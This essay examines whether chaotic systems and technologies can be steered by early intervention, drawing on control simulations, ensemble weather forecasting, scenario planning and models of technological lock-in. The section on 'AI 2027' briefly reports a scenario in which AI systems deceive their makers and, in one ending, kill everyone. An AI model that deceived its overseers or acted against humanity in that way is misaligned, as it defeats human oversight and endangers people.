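In *Evaluation of the effectiveness of an intervention strategy in a control simulation*, Nagai, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked whether model predictive control, an established engineering method, could work with less. The controller searches at regular intervals for the series of nudges with the best predicted outcome over a short period ahead. It applies the first few, then searches again with new measurements. The group penalised any predicted value in the wrong wing and ran the method from the same 40 starting points. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded, with the original method first and model predictive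 control second.

| Forecast length | Nudge size 0.05 | Nudge size 0.2 | Nudge size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 steps (a quarter circuit) | not tested / 0% | not tested / 0% | not tested / 100% |
| 113 steps (1.5 circuits) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 72.5% | 2.5% / 60% |
| 226 steps (3 circuits) | 55% / 7.5% | 67.5% / 80% | 20% / 12.5% |
| 301 steps (4 circuits) | 97.5% / 15% | 82.5% / 72.5% | 52.5% / 2.5% |

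Model predictive control kept the system in one wing in every run while forecasting only a quarter of a circuit ahead, but it needed nudges about ten times larger than the best ones in the original method. It also nudged at every step, whereas the original method nudged only after an alarm. The commenter on the pinball essay described this substitution of force for foresight. A refined version, which gradually lengthened the forecast during the search, raised the success rate at 19 steps and a nudge size of 0.2 from zero to 82.5%, but computing time rose from 378 seconds to more than 16,000.

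In *Leading the Lorenz 63 system toward the prescribed regime*, Kawasaki and Kotsuki (2024) also found that model predictive control greatly shortened the forecasts needed, with an explicit limit on the size of the nudges.

Staying in one wing is a proxy for avoiding harm, and Miyoshi and Sun caution that one side of the model may not be desirable in every respect. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) tried to prevent rare extremes directly in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*. Their model has 40 variables, which represent a weather quantity at 40 places around a circle of latitude, and its errors double about every two days. They ran it for 100 simulated years and defined the 200 highest six-hourly peaks as extremes, or about two a year. Then they repeated the 100 years with a controller that received measurements every six hours and made ten forecasts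 each time. If any forecast contained an extreme, the controller nudged the system towards a forecast that did not.

Nudges larger than half the typical error in the estimated state eliminated nearly all the extremes when combined with forecasts of at least four days. Even the least effective combination, two-day forecasts with the smallest nudges, removed more than 40% of them. Random nudges again changed nothing. Once the nudges were large enough, extending the forecasts to as long as 14 days helped little more and triggered more alarms, and therefore more nudging. Sun and colleagues judged four days a good compromise.

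Here too, changing a parameter could work without any forecasts. The model contains a constant that represents outside forcing, set to 8 in these experiments. If it is small enough, the chaos disappears and all 40 values settle at the same level. In the real atmosphere, the comparable change would be to reduce the heating that drives the weather, which would be a large intervention.

In *Regime identification and control of extremes*, Liu, Huang and Lall (2025) gave the controller a less artificial task. Their three-variable model of the jet stream includes seasonal changes and continual random noise. Stronger, winter-like forcing made extreme swings more frequent. The controller estimated the probability of entering a dangerous pattern and acted when that probability was high. It acted on only 2.5% of steps but substantially reduced the extreme peaks. However, the run was only 2,000 steps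 long, and the definition of danger was a rule of thumb.

### From toy models to storms

The next step up is a model that contains a storm. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) simulated an idealised tropical cyclone in a regional weather model with a grid spacing of five kilometres. Their controller took in measurements every hour, ran 100 one-hour forecasts, and calculated where removing water vapour would weaken the storm. It could remove vapour only from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the centre. Over three simulated days, the useful places were about 250 km from the centre, on the side with the strongest convection, and they moved around the storm. The storm weakened in five of the six experiments, all except the one that confined the interventions to the smallest areas.

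Sawada and colleagues suggest that drying the air over less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time might be enough to weaken a cyclone, if the location changes as the storm develops. Most earlier proposals involved much larger areas. In one earlier analysis, researchers found that weakening a cyclone by cooling the ocean would take about 100,000 square kilometres, which they considered infeasible. But for the smaller areas to be enough, the air there would have to lose about as much moisture as if evaporation from the sea fell by 25 to 50%. Sawada and colleagues had no practical way to do that, and they did not measure how often the method would succeed over many storms.

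In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) make the most ambitious proposal, which is to redirect disasters such as hurricanes and freezes with small, well-timed disturbances upstream. They tested the idea on three past events in Aurora, a machine-learning weather model, disturbing the simulated atmosphere once per event at two or three places where small differences grow fastest. In the simulations, a disturbance seven days before landfall moved Hurricane Sandy's track by about 322 km. The Texas freeze of 2021 became about 10°C less severe, and an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air, carried about 5% less moisture.

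The disturbances covered a small area but warmed the air by 7 to 10°C. Aurora was trained on past weather, which may include nothing like such a patch of warm air. Selz and Craig's test of Pangu-Weather is another reason for caution, because it showed that a machine-learning model can forecast well and still get the growth of very small differences wrong.

A disturbance a week ahead will change a hurricane's track, but it is hard to know beforehand that it will move the track away from a city, and to correct the track if it doesn't. Huang and colleagues applied each disturbance once, with no later correction, so they tested sensitivity more than control. They say it remains an open question how to deliver the disturbances and monitor the results, and they call for comparisons between large sets of disturbed and undisturbed simulations.

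The United States has tried to weaken real hurricanes. In September 1961 an aircraft carried eight canisters of silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther (the eyewall). The silver iodide was meant to freeze water in the clouds and so disrupt the storm. A second aircraft then measured less kinetic energy near the eyewall. Project Stormfury followed in 1962 and ran into the early 1980s, but it never confirmed a reliable effect.

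Hurricanes strengthen and weaken on their own, so winds that dropped after seeding might have dropped anyway. Researchers could not rerun Esther without the silver iodide to find out. Comparing many seeded storms with many unseeded ones might have separated the effect of seeding from natural variation, but the project carried out only a few experiments.

An intervention's effect can sometimes be detected despite natural variation. In 2017, researchers in the SNOWIE field project released silver iodide into winter clouds and used radar, airborne probes and chemical tracers to follow the result from the first ice crystals to snow on the ground. They could attribute the snow to the seeding because they observed every step in between. But there were few steps, and making some snow fall is a much smaller aim than changing a hurricane's course.

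### What steering requires

The successful experiments had four features in common. The experiments give some idea of how much each feature matters, but they don't show whether technology development has them.

Controllers need observations, and recent ones seem to matter more than complete ones. When Sun and colleagues gave the controller observations from only half of the 40 places, its success rate hardly fell, although it had to nudge more. When it received observations from all 40 but only once a day instead of every six hours, it removed noticeably fewer extremes and used much more force. It also nudged up to 19 times based on a single day-old forecast.

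The controller also needs a model that is accurate over the short range. In the experiments on Lorenz's models, the controller generally had the same equations as the system it was controlling, an advantage no real forecaster has. Sun and colleagues say their method can't work if the model fails to predict extremes. Feedback can compensate for much of the error in the estimate of the present state, since new measurements keep arriving. It compensates less well when the model is wrong about what a nudge does, because each correction may then push the system in the wrong direction.

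Steering also requires a means of acting in the right place. In the 40-variable model, nudging only the location of the predicted extreme removed more than 60% of extremes, while nudging one random location removed about 20%. For the real atmosphere, the lack of a way to make such nudges is probably the largest gap. The meteorologist Eugenia Kalnay suggested to Physics World that wind turbines might provide them by briefly changing their drag, but stressed that the example was hypothetical.

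The last condition is repetition. When Miyoshi and Sun withheld the small nudges that had not prevented a crossing by themselves, the success rate fell sharply, so those nudges had helped by accumulating. Repetition also matters for learning. Stormfury's scientists needed many hurricanes to find out whether their method worked, whereas the simulated controllers did not have to find out because they started with the correct equations. A danger that can happen only once may leave time for many corrections beforehand, but there are no earlier cases from which to learn whether the corrections help.

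## Ensemble forecasts and scenarios as guides to action

Nobody can yet steer a hurricane, but people in its path can board up their windows or leave. To decide whether to act, they need an estimate of how likely the storm is to reach them and a way to judge whether that chance justifies the trouble. Forecasters get the estimate from an ensemble, a set of forecasts run with slightly different starting states or models. The spread of the forecasts shows how uncertain the outcome is.

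Single forecasts may be good on average and still fail badly on days when errors grow unusually fast. In October 1987 British forecasters missed a storm that brought hurricane-force gusts to southern England. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, points out that knowing the day's forecast was unreliable would not have helped much. People would have learned that the forecast of a fairly quiet day might be wrong, but not that a violent storm was possible. They could have learned that from an ensemble in which some forecasts contained the storm.

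### How forecasters build an ensemble

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an ensemble since late 1992. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) describes the ensemble as a control run, which starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere's present state, and 50 other members that differ from it.

1. Forecasters estimate the present state several times over, each time altering the measurements and the model within their likely errors. The differences between these estimates show how uncertain the starting state is, and each member starts from the best estimate plus one such difference.
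2. They add further small disturbances of the kinds that will grow fastest over the next two days.
3. They run the weather model from each starting state for 15 days, with random changes to its treatment of clouds and other processes too small for its grid.
4. They count. If 10 of 50 members bring a hurricane to a city on Thursday, the raw probability is 20%.

Steps 2 and 3 are there because simpler versions produced too little spread. When one of Palmer's colleagues added random noise to the starting state, the model smoothed it away. Disturbances aimed at unstable patterns did grow, but the members were still too alike after a week, and in the tropics after only three days. Larger disturbances at the start would have made the first few days look too uncertain. The main problem was that every member used the same model as if it were exact. Random changes to the model eventually improved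 the tropical forecasts by about four days.

Google DeepMind gets its variety in another way. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained four neural networks separately, so that the differences between them reflect uncertainty about the right model. At every six-hour step, each member also receives 32 fresh random numbers, which alter the network's calculation everywhere on the globe at once. In training, a network makes two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, of a quantity such as the temperature at one place. If the true value turns out to be $y$, the penalty is

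$$\frac{|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|}{2}-\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}$$

The first term is the average error of the two forecasts. With that term alone, the network would score best by giving the same middle-of-the-range forecast twice. The second term reduces the penalty when the two forecasts differ, and over many cases the penalty is lowest when the forecasts vary as much as the weather does.

### Checking the probabilities

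The share of ensemble members that predict an event is a trustworthy probability only if it is calibrated, or reliable, meaning that events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. Raw shares are often not calibrated. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, give the example of an event that happens only 40% of the time when half the members predict it. Such biases tend to be steady, so the forecaster can use past records to correct the forecast to 40%.

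Another check compares an ensemble's spread with its error. If the real atmosphere behaves like one more member of the ensemble, it should on average be about as far from the ensemble's mean as the members are. A ratio of spread to error below 1 means the forecasts are overconfident. Alet and colleagues found ratios close to 1 at all lead times when they tested their method on 2023 weather. For the tracks of tropical cyclones, *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* (2026) reports a ratio near 0.9 in a very large machine-learning ensemble, which is slightly overconfident but about as good as the ensembles that weather services use. The spread of the tracks grew from 40–50 km at the start to 500–550 km after seven days.

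These checks need many outcomes, and rarer events need more. A forecaster needs around 800 independent cases to find out, to within about one percentage point, whether events forecast at 2% happen 2% of the time. Weather services collect that many quickly because they forecast every day for the whole globe, but nobody has records of 800 technology transitions.

Weather forecasts have also become more accurate, which is separate from calibration. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* in August 2026, the company's cyclone model forecasts a storm's track, strength and extent of winds three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead. This is an average over the storms of 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica. DeepMind ran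 50 ensemble members that year and increased the number to 1,000 in 2026 to capture rare but dangerous outcomes.

### What an ensemble misses

If an event has probability $p$ and the ensemble has $n$ independent members, the chance that no member shows the event is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an event has a 2% chance of happening, there is a 36% chance that no member of a 50-member ensemble shows it. There is a 37% chance that exactly one member does, which gives the correct estimate of 2%, and about a 26% chance that two or more do, which gives an estimate at least double the true probability. A 1,000-member ensemble almost never misses a 2% event, but it has a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand event.

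Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, measured how much adding members improves an ensemble weather forecast. They trained 29 neural networks and ran each from 256 starting states, which made 7,424 members for every day of the summer of 2023. In a ten-day forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, 10 members of a 58-member ensemble predicted extreme heat, a probability of 17%. With so few members, sampling error left a range from 8.6% to 28%. The full ensemble gave 18%, with a range from 17.1% to 18.9%. Across the summer's warm spells, the real temperature exceeded every member of ECMWF's ensemble in about 3.5% of cases, and in most of these the huge ensemble had at least one member that was hot enough. Nearly all the benefit was in forecasting extremes, since the huge ensemble beat the 58-member one by less than about 5% on ordinary scores of overall accuracy.

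More members do nothing about errors that all the members share. Suppose an event's true probability is 2%, but a fault in the model makes it happen in only 0.5% of runs. About 37 of 7,424 members will show it, and the sampling error will be under a tenth of a percentage point. The answer looks very precise and is four times too low. Machine-learning weather models have a fault of this kind, since they persistently underestimate how strong cyclones get, as Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, note. (DeepMind trained its cyclone model on the records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as on global weather.)

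Using several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and the 29 networks had the same design and training data. Even ensembles of physical models have this problem at longer range. Palmer reports that many forecasts of a season's rainfall are far from reliable, apparently because the ensembles misrepresent the errors in their models. A forecaster can use the record of past events to correct a steady bias, as in the example of the 50% that should have been 40%, but there is no such record for a kind of event that has never happened.

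### When a probability is high enough to act on

Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and the harm, if it comes, costs $L$. Doing nothing costs $pL$ on average. If the precaution prevents the whole loss, taking it costs $C$ whatever happens, so it pays to act when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain this cost-loss rule with cases such as a regional governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. If evacuating costs a tenth of what the hurricane would cost without an evacuation, the governor should order it whenever the probability of the hurricane exceeds 10%.

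Most precautions remove only part of the risk. If an action removes a fraction $r$ of it, acting costs $C + (1-r)pL$ on average, and this is less than $pL$ when

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

Zhu and colleagues use a slightly different form of the same rule, dividing the cost by the part of the loss that the user can prevent. With $C = 1$ and $L = 100$, a perfect precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds 1%. If the precaution removes only a quarter of the risk, the threshold rises to 4%.

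If the probability of harm is 2% on each of a thousand occasions, acting every time costs 1,000. Without action, about 20 of those occasions would bring the harm, for a total loss of 2,000, so the perfect precaution saves a net 1,000. The weaker one prevents only 500 of the loss, so it costs 500 more than it saves. An argument for early action therefore needs an estimate of the precaution's effectiveness, $r$, as well as of the danger, but advocates tend to talk mostly about the danger.

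The rule also shows why small ensembles serve some people badly. With 50 members, the lowest probability above zero is 2%, so someone with a threshold of 1% can't use the count to tell whether the risk is just above or below it. Even an event with a true probability of 5% could plausibly appear in none of the 50. Zhu and colleagues tested a 14-member ensemble and found that users with very low cost-loss ratios would have done better to ignore it and go by the event's long-run frequency. Richardson, in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, says that going beyond 30 to 50 members changes a standard score little, but can bring significant gains to people who face large losses and can protect themselves cheaply. A society facing a rare, high-impact risk is in the same position.

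For anyone who acts at a probability of 2%, no event will follow 49 out of 50 precautions. The rule recommends this, but the public may not see those precautions as justified. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add to the model a probability $q$ that people act on a warning. If $q$ is fixed, the threshold stays at $C/L$ and warnings do less good. If false alarms lower $q$, a forecaster has a reason to warn only at higher probabilities.

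For a technology, people usually do not agree on the $p$ to put into the rule. This matters less when all the serious estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. If informed people's estimates run from 6% to 40% and the threshold is 4%, they can still agree to act. Estimates from 0.1% to 20% would fall on both sides of that threshold, so the rule could not settle the question, and averaging them would only hide the dispute. That is a case of deep uncertainty, which calls for methods that can give some guidance without a probability.

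### Scenario planning at Shell

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Planners use it to test their plans and do not assign it a probability. The best-known practitioner was the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Wack, who ran this work at Shell from 1971 to 1981, describes it in *Scenarios* (1985).

Since 1965 Shell had planned from six-year forecasts that assumed more of the same. Wack complained that forecasts are often right, because the world often doesn't change much, but go wrong when it does, which is when a company needs them. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

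His first scenarios were not much use. In France he took two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market, and combined them into four futures. These gave managers four obvious, conflicting strategies and no help in choosing between them. In 1971 Shell's planners tried again with four worldwide scenarios: business as usual, much higher taxes by the oil-producing countries, low economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. These were internally consistent and covered a wide range, but top management could not use them either.

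It helped to separate what was truly uncertain from what earlier events had already decided. Wack compares this to heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict that something extraordinary will happen at the foot of the Himalayas in two days and in cities further downstream some days later. Shell's planners looked for similarly predictable developments in oil, one producing country at a time. In all four scenarios, Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink relative to its production, so Iran would probably stop expanding production and try to raise prices. Shell could therefore plan for this without knowing which scenario would come true.

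Shell's managers were then prepared for the possibility of the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. This is only suggestive evidence for the method, because it is one company's success as told by the planner responsible, and nobody has a comparable record of firms that wrote scenarios and gained nothing. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less farsighted but had a far deeper impact because senior leaders had taken ownership of them. Even then, the practice became established only after training and a redesign of the company's planning system.

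### Robust decision making

Wack worked with a handful of stories. At RAND, an American research institute, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making, which uses computers to test plans against far more futures than a planner could write up. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), they ask which actions today would be consistent with our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

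1. List the available plans and decide what would count as success.
2. Run each plan through a model many times, under many different combinations of assumptions.
3. Find the futures in which each plan fails, and work out what they have in common.
4. Revise the plans to cope with those futures, and run them again.

Lempert and Popper describe the aim as a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives whatever happens. Such a plan often has a built-in way to change. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy that ensures emissions fall, with a safety valve to keep the cost from going too high. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to choosing which munitions to buy.

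Robust decision making and ensemble forecasting both involve running a model many times, but their results mean different things. ECMWF varies its starting states in proportion to their likely errors, so the share of ensemble members that show an outcome estimates its probability. In robust decision making, the analyst picks assumptions to cover the range of what might be true, so failure in 300 of 1,000 runs does not mean that a plan has a 30% chance of failing.

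One way to compare plans across futures is by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out in a given future than the best plan for that future. The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here is an invented example with three plans for a new technology. The danger, if it appears, does 100 units of damage. Restricting the use that people expect to be dangerous costs 30 units. It prevents 95 units of damage if they are right about the use and none if they are wrong. Building the capacity to respond costs 10 units and halves the damage in either case. Each cell gives the total cost, with the regret in brackets.

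| Plan | No serious danger | Danger in the expected use | Danger in another use | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the expected use | 30 (30) | 35 (0) | 130 (70) | 70 |
| Build capacity to respond | 10 (10) | 60 (25) | 60 (0) | 25 |
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 100 (65) | 100 (40) | 65 |

Minimax regret favours building capacity, although that is the best plan in only one of the three futures. Its regret is largest in the middle column, where a restriction would have done much better. A revised plan would build the capacity and draft the restriction in advance, but bring the restriction into force only if monitoring detects danger in the expected use. If this plan's losses in the three futures were 12, 45 and 62, its regrets would be 12, 10 and 2, and the largest regret would fall from 25 to 12. This improvement depends on monitoring detecting the danger in time.

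The rule has a serious weakness, which is that it gives full weight to any future that somebody puts on the list, however far-fetched. The table recommends spending 10 on capacity even if the chance of danger is one in a million. A simple remedy is to work out how probable the danger would have to be for the plan to pay. Capacity costs 10 and removes half of a loss of 100, so by the cost-loss rule it beats doing nothing when the danger is more likely than

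$$\frac{10}{0.5 \times 100} = 20\%$$

The restriction beats capacity only if the probability of danger in the expected use is above 44%, and that threshold rises if the danger might turn up elsewhere. If the damage were 10,000 units instead of 100, capacity would be worth building at any probability above 0.2%. To use these figures, people only have to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold, which is much easier to argue about than its exact value.

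### *AI 2027* as a scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI. They drew on trends, wargames and comments from experts. In the story, AI systems take over the programming and then the research at a leading American company, and each generation helps build a more capable one. There are signs that the newest system is deceiving its makers. A small committee has to decide on inconclusive evidence whether to slow down, with a Chinese rival close behind. In one of the story's two endings, the AI kills everyone by 2030.

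The authors have revised their dates in both directions. By January 2026 they expected AI to be able to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo responded that their timelines had already been longer than 2027 when they published, and were now "a bit longer still". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, then moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. This milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had expected slower progress from the start, notes that the authors drifted towards its position during 2025 and "snapped back"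 in early 2026.

These shifts matter less to someone using *AI 2027* to test plans than to someone using it to predict dates. Someone testing plans can ask whether a proposed law would give that committee the authority to stop a training run, whether anyone outside the company would know that the committee was meeting, and whether a government could reach a decision in weeks. The answers are much the same whether the moment comes in 2027 or 2032, though the date affects which preparations there is time for.

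Two endings that branch from one story are a narrow test compared with the range of futures that robust decision making would use. An analyst following that method would vary how fast the research speeds up, how many companies are near the front, and whether the signs of deception appear at all, then look for the combinations in which a given plan fails. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project went from describing a future to proposing what to do, with the release of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

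### Vivid stories and their probabilities

Critics of scenarios worry that a vivid story feels more probable than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its event was a special case of the first group's. Each added detail makes a story less likely to be true. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

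The usual reply is that scenarios exist to test plans, so their probability doesn't matter. Harvard Business Review (2013) says that Shell's kind of scenario planning was never really about predicting the future. Shell's history partly supports this. In its 1971 scenarios, oil-producing countries sharply raised their take at a renegotiation due in 1975. The price shock came in 1973, after a war. The scenarios had the wrong date and trigger, but they were still worth considering.

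But the reply only partly applies to *AI 2027*, which presented its scenario as a best guess of what might happen, and many readers took the year in the title as a forecast. Its authors published a post in January 2026 to correct misunderstandings about how their dates had changed. The reply also doesn't address how to choose which futures to test, where a well-told story has an advantage over a dull one that is just as likely.

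The reply seems right about finding flaws but wrong about setting budgets. One plausible scenario is enough to show that a plan has a flaw, but how much to spend on fixing it depends on how likely the scenario is, or at least on whether its probability exceeds the break-even figure. A government that builds response capacity after reading *AI 2027* can fairly say that it doesn't know the exact probability. Given the costs in the table, though, it does have to believe that the danger is more likely than 20% or that the damage would be far greater than 100.

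## How technology development differs from a physical system

Weather forecasters know the physical laws that govern the atmosphere, they can check their forecasts every day, and their forecasts don't change the weather. People trying to influence a technology have none of these advantages. However, a law or technical standard can stay in force for decades, whereas a nudge to the atmosphere leaves nothing in place to keep its effect on course.

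### No known equations

The simulated controllers that steered Lorenz's fluid could generally use the fluid's own equations to make forecasts. Nobody has equations for how a technology develops, and it isn't clear that the process is chaotic in the strict sense. AI Impacts found that road traffic provides some of the clearest evidence of chaos in groups of people, and thinks it plausible that societies are chaotic in some respects and predictable in others.

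In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) model a technology's cost as a steady yearly percentage change plus random shocks. This statistical model forecasts fairly well, but it doesn't include the causes of cost changes, so a government can't use it to predict what a tax or a ban would do. As the economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976, a relationship measured under one policy may also break down under another, because people adapt to the new policy.

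Even a good causal model would have limits. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines economists who know about all future wars, earthquakes, cartels and technological possibilities. If some markets magnify small events, these economists still could not predict the economy with certainty, because any finite model leaves some events out. Arthur compares this to weather forecasting, where motions too small for the observing network to detect can eventually cause large forecast errors.

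Technology development lacks equations like those that describe a physical system, which makes early intervention harder. This is less of a problem for backup systems and trained staff, which can be useful in many possible futures.

### One history instead of many

A technology transition happens only once. Farmer and Lafond partly addressed this problem by pooling data from many technologies. The record for a single technology is often only 15 or 20 years long, too short to test a forecasting method. They assumed that all the technologies follow the same kind of random process, each with its own rate of improvement, so they could check thousands of forecasts together.

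Pooling helps with forecasting a trend but much less with finding out what an intervention does. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, separates conditional questions (if this happens, how likely is that?) from causal ones (would this bring that about?). For example, accidents could be more common when a government regulates a technology early, even if the rules prevent accidents, because governments tend to regulate technologies that already look dangerous.

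The Forecasting Research Institute is studying such questions with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it forward many times to see how that change affects the whole range of outcomes. The real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but Alexander hopes the game will at least show how much worse AI forecasters do on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

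Having only one history makes early intervention harder, mainly because people learn so little from earlier attempts.

### People who react to forecasts and rules

Forecasts of a technology can help bring about what they describe. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became something of a target, and from the 1990s chip makers wrote shared roadmaps to keep up with it. Similarly, suppliers and distributors increasingly backed the home video system VHS over its rival Betamax because they saw others doing so and expected it to win, as Puffert explains in *Path Dependence*.

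Some forecasts fail because people act on them. AI Impacts notes that if someone found a predictable pattern in financial markets, traders would exploit it until it disappeared. A warning about a technology can also prompt people to prevent the harm, which makes the warning look mistaken.

People also react to rules. American fuel-economy standards were less strict for light trucks than for cars, which gave manufacturers a reason to sell more light trucks. Arthur considers a policy that would let the first users of an unproven technology claim compensation from later users. If the right to compensation covers only a narrow design, later users can easily get around it, and if it covers a whole technology, it discourages others from exploring.

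This difference can make early intervention easier or harder. A credible commitment to buy a safer design may lead an industry to change before any law takes effect. But whoever writes an early restriction has to foresee how people will avoid it, before many of them have had a reason to try.

### Laws and standards that persist

The British engineer George Stephenson had worked on a tramway near Newcastle where horses pulled coal carts on rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. He used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, although his rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. The railway opened in 1830 and became a model for others. More than half the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge, although engineers have usually favoured a wider one.

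The railway gauge has outlasted all of the original track because new wagons had to fit existing track, new track had to fit existing wagons, and each new line benefited from matching its neighbours. Puffert reports that Spain, which chose a different gauge, has put off converting because it would cost an estimated $5 billion.

Persistence makes early intervention easier, because an early choice can keep its effect without anyone repeating it, but persistence also makes mistakes last. In the nineteenth century, British regulation protected the mining companies that owned most coal wagons from unfair treatment by the railways. By the early twentieth century, the same rules forced railways to carry small, antiquated wagons at fixed rates or pay heavy compensation. According to research by Peter Scott that Puffert cites, modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by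 about 56%. The old wagons stayed until the government nationalised both the mines and the railways after the Second World War.

### How early accidents can pick a winner

In a path-dependent process, the result depends on the order of past events as well as present conditions. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) contains the standard model of how this can end in lock-in.

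In Arthur's example, technologies A and B compete to replace an old one. Each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose whichever technology is worth more to them then. Half of them, the R buyers, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S buyers, prefer B. If $n_A$ people have already chosen A and $n_B$ have chosen B, the values are as follows.

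| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R | $10 + 0.1\,n_A$ | $8 + 0.1\,n_B$ |
| S | $8 + 0.1\,n_A$ | $10 + 0.1\,n_B$ |

An S buyer abandons B once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, because the lead is then worth more than the buyer's natural preference of 2. From that point everyone chooses A, and B never recovers. The same happens in reverse if B leads by more than 20. Before either lead exceeds 20, each new buyer is equally likely to move the lead by one toward A or toward B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which eventually reaches one of them. With barriers at 21, this takes an average of 21², or 441, buyers.

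A shorter run needs stronger returns. Let each earlier adoption add 0.5 instead of 0.1, so that a lead of 5 is enough, and let buyers follow their natural preference if both technologies are worth the same to them. There are 22 buyers, 11 of each type, and the first 11 arrive in this order:

| Arrival | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
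| Type | R | S | R | R | S | R | R | S | R | R | R |
| A's lead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Eight people have chosen A and three have chosen B. For the next S buyer, A is worth 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 12 and B is worth 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 11.5, so this buyer chooses A, as does everyone after. In the end, 19 people have chosen A and 3 have chosen B. If every R among the first 11 buyers had been an S and every S an R, the same 22 people would have ended with 19 choosing B and 3 choosing A.

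With A ahead by $x$ and neither technology locked in, A's chance of winning is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{x+5}{10}$$

The first buyer moves A's chance of winning from 50% to 60% by choosing A, or to 40% by choosing B. A government that paid the first three buyers to take A would raise A's chance to 80%, at a cost of at most about 4.5 units of value. If it waited until A led 19 to 3 and then wanted B to win, it would have to pay the next S buyer more than 6 units, or an R buyer more than 10. It would have to pay twelve buyers in a row before any buyer would choose B without being paid.

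Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the outset. He is less encouraging about keeping two such technologies in balance, because a small subsidy doesn't help the one that has fallen behind and a large one can drive out the leader.

Lorenz's model fluid is always sensitive to small changes, but they don't alter its long-run averages. Arthur's model market is sensitive only near the start, when small changes can determine the long-run outcome. Early intervention is therefore much more promising in Arthur's market, provided someone knows which technology to favour.

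The model also holds only if returns keep rising. If they level off, both technologies may survive. If they fall, as they do when hydroelectric power runs out of good dam sites, early chance events average out. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton.

### How often does the wrong technology win?

Neither technology in that example is better for everyone. Arthur also gave a version in which all buyers are alike and end up choosing the worse option. A is worth $10 + 0.1\,n_A$ to each buyer and B is worth $4 + 0.3\,n_B$. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. Over 100 buyers, A delivers a total value of 1,495, but if everyone had chosen B, the total would have been 1,885.

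The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that someone could profit from preventing this. Suppose a company owns B and pays early buyers the difference between B's value and A's. The first buyer needs 6 units, the second 5.7, and so on, until B is worth as much as A after 20 buyers. The subsidies total 63 units, compared with a gain of 390 over the first 100 buyers. The company can later recover part of that gain through higher prices.

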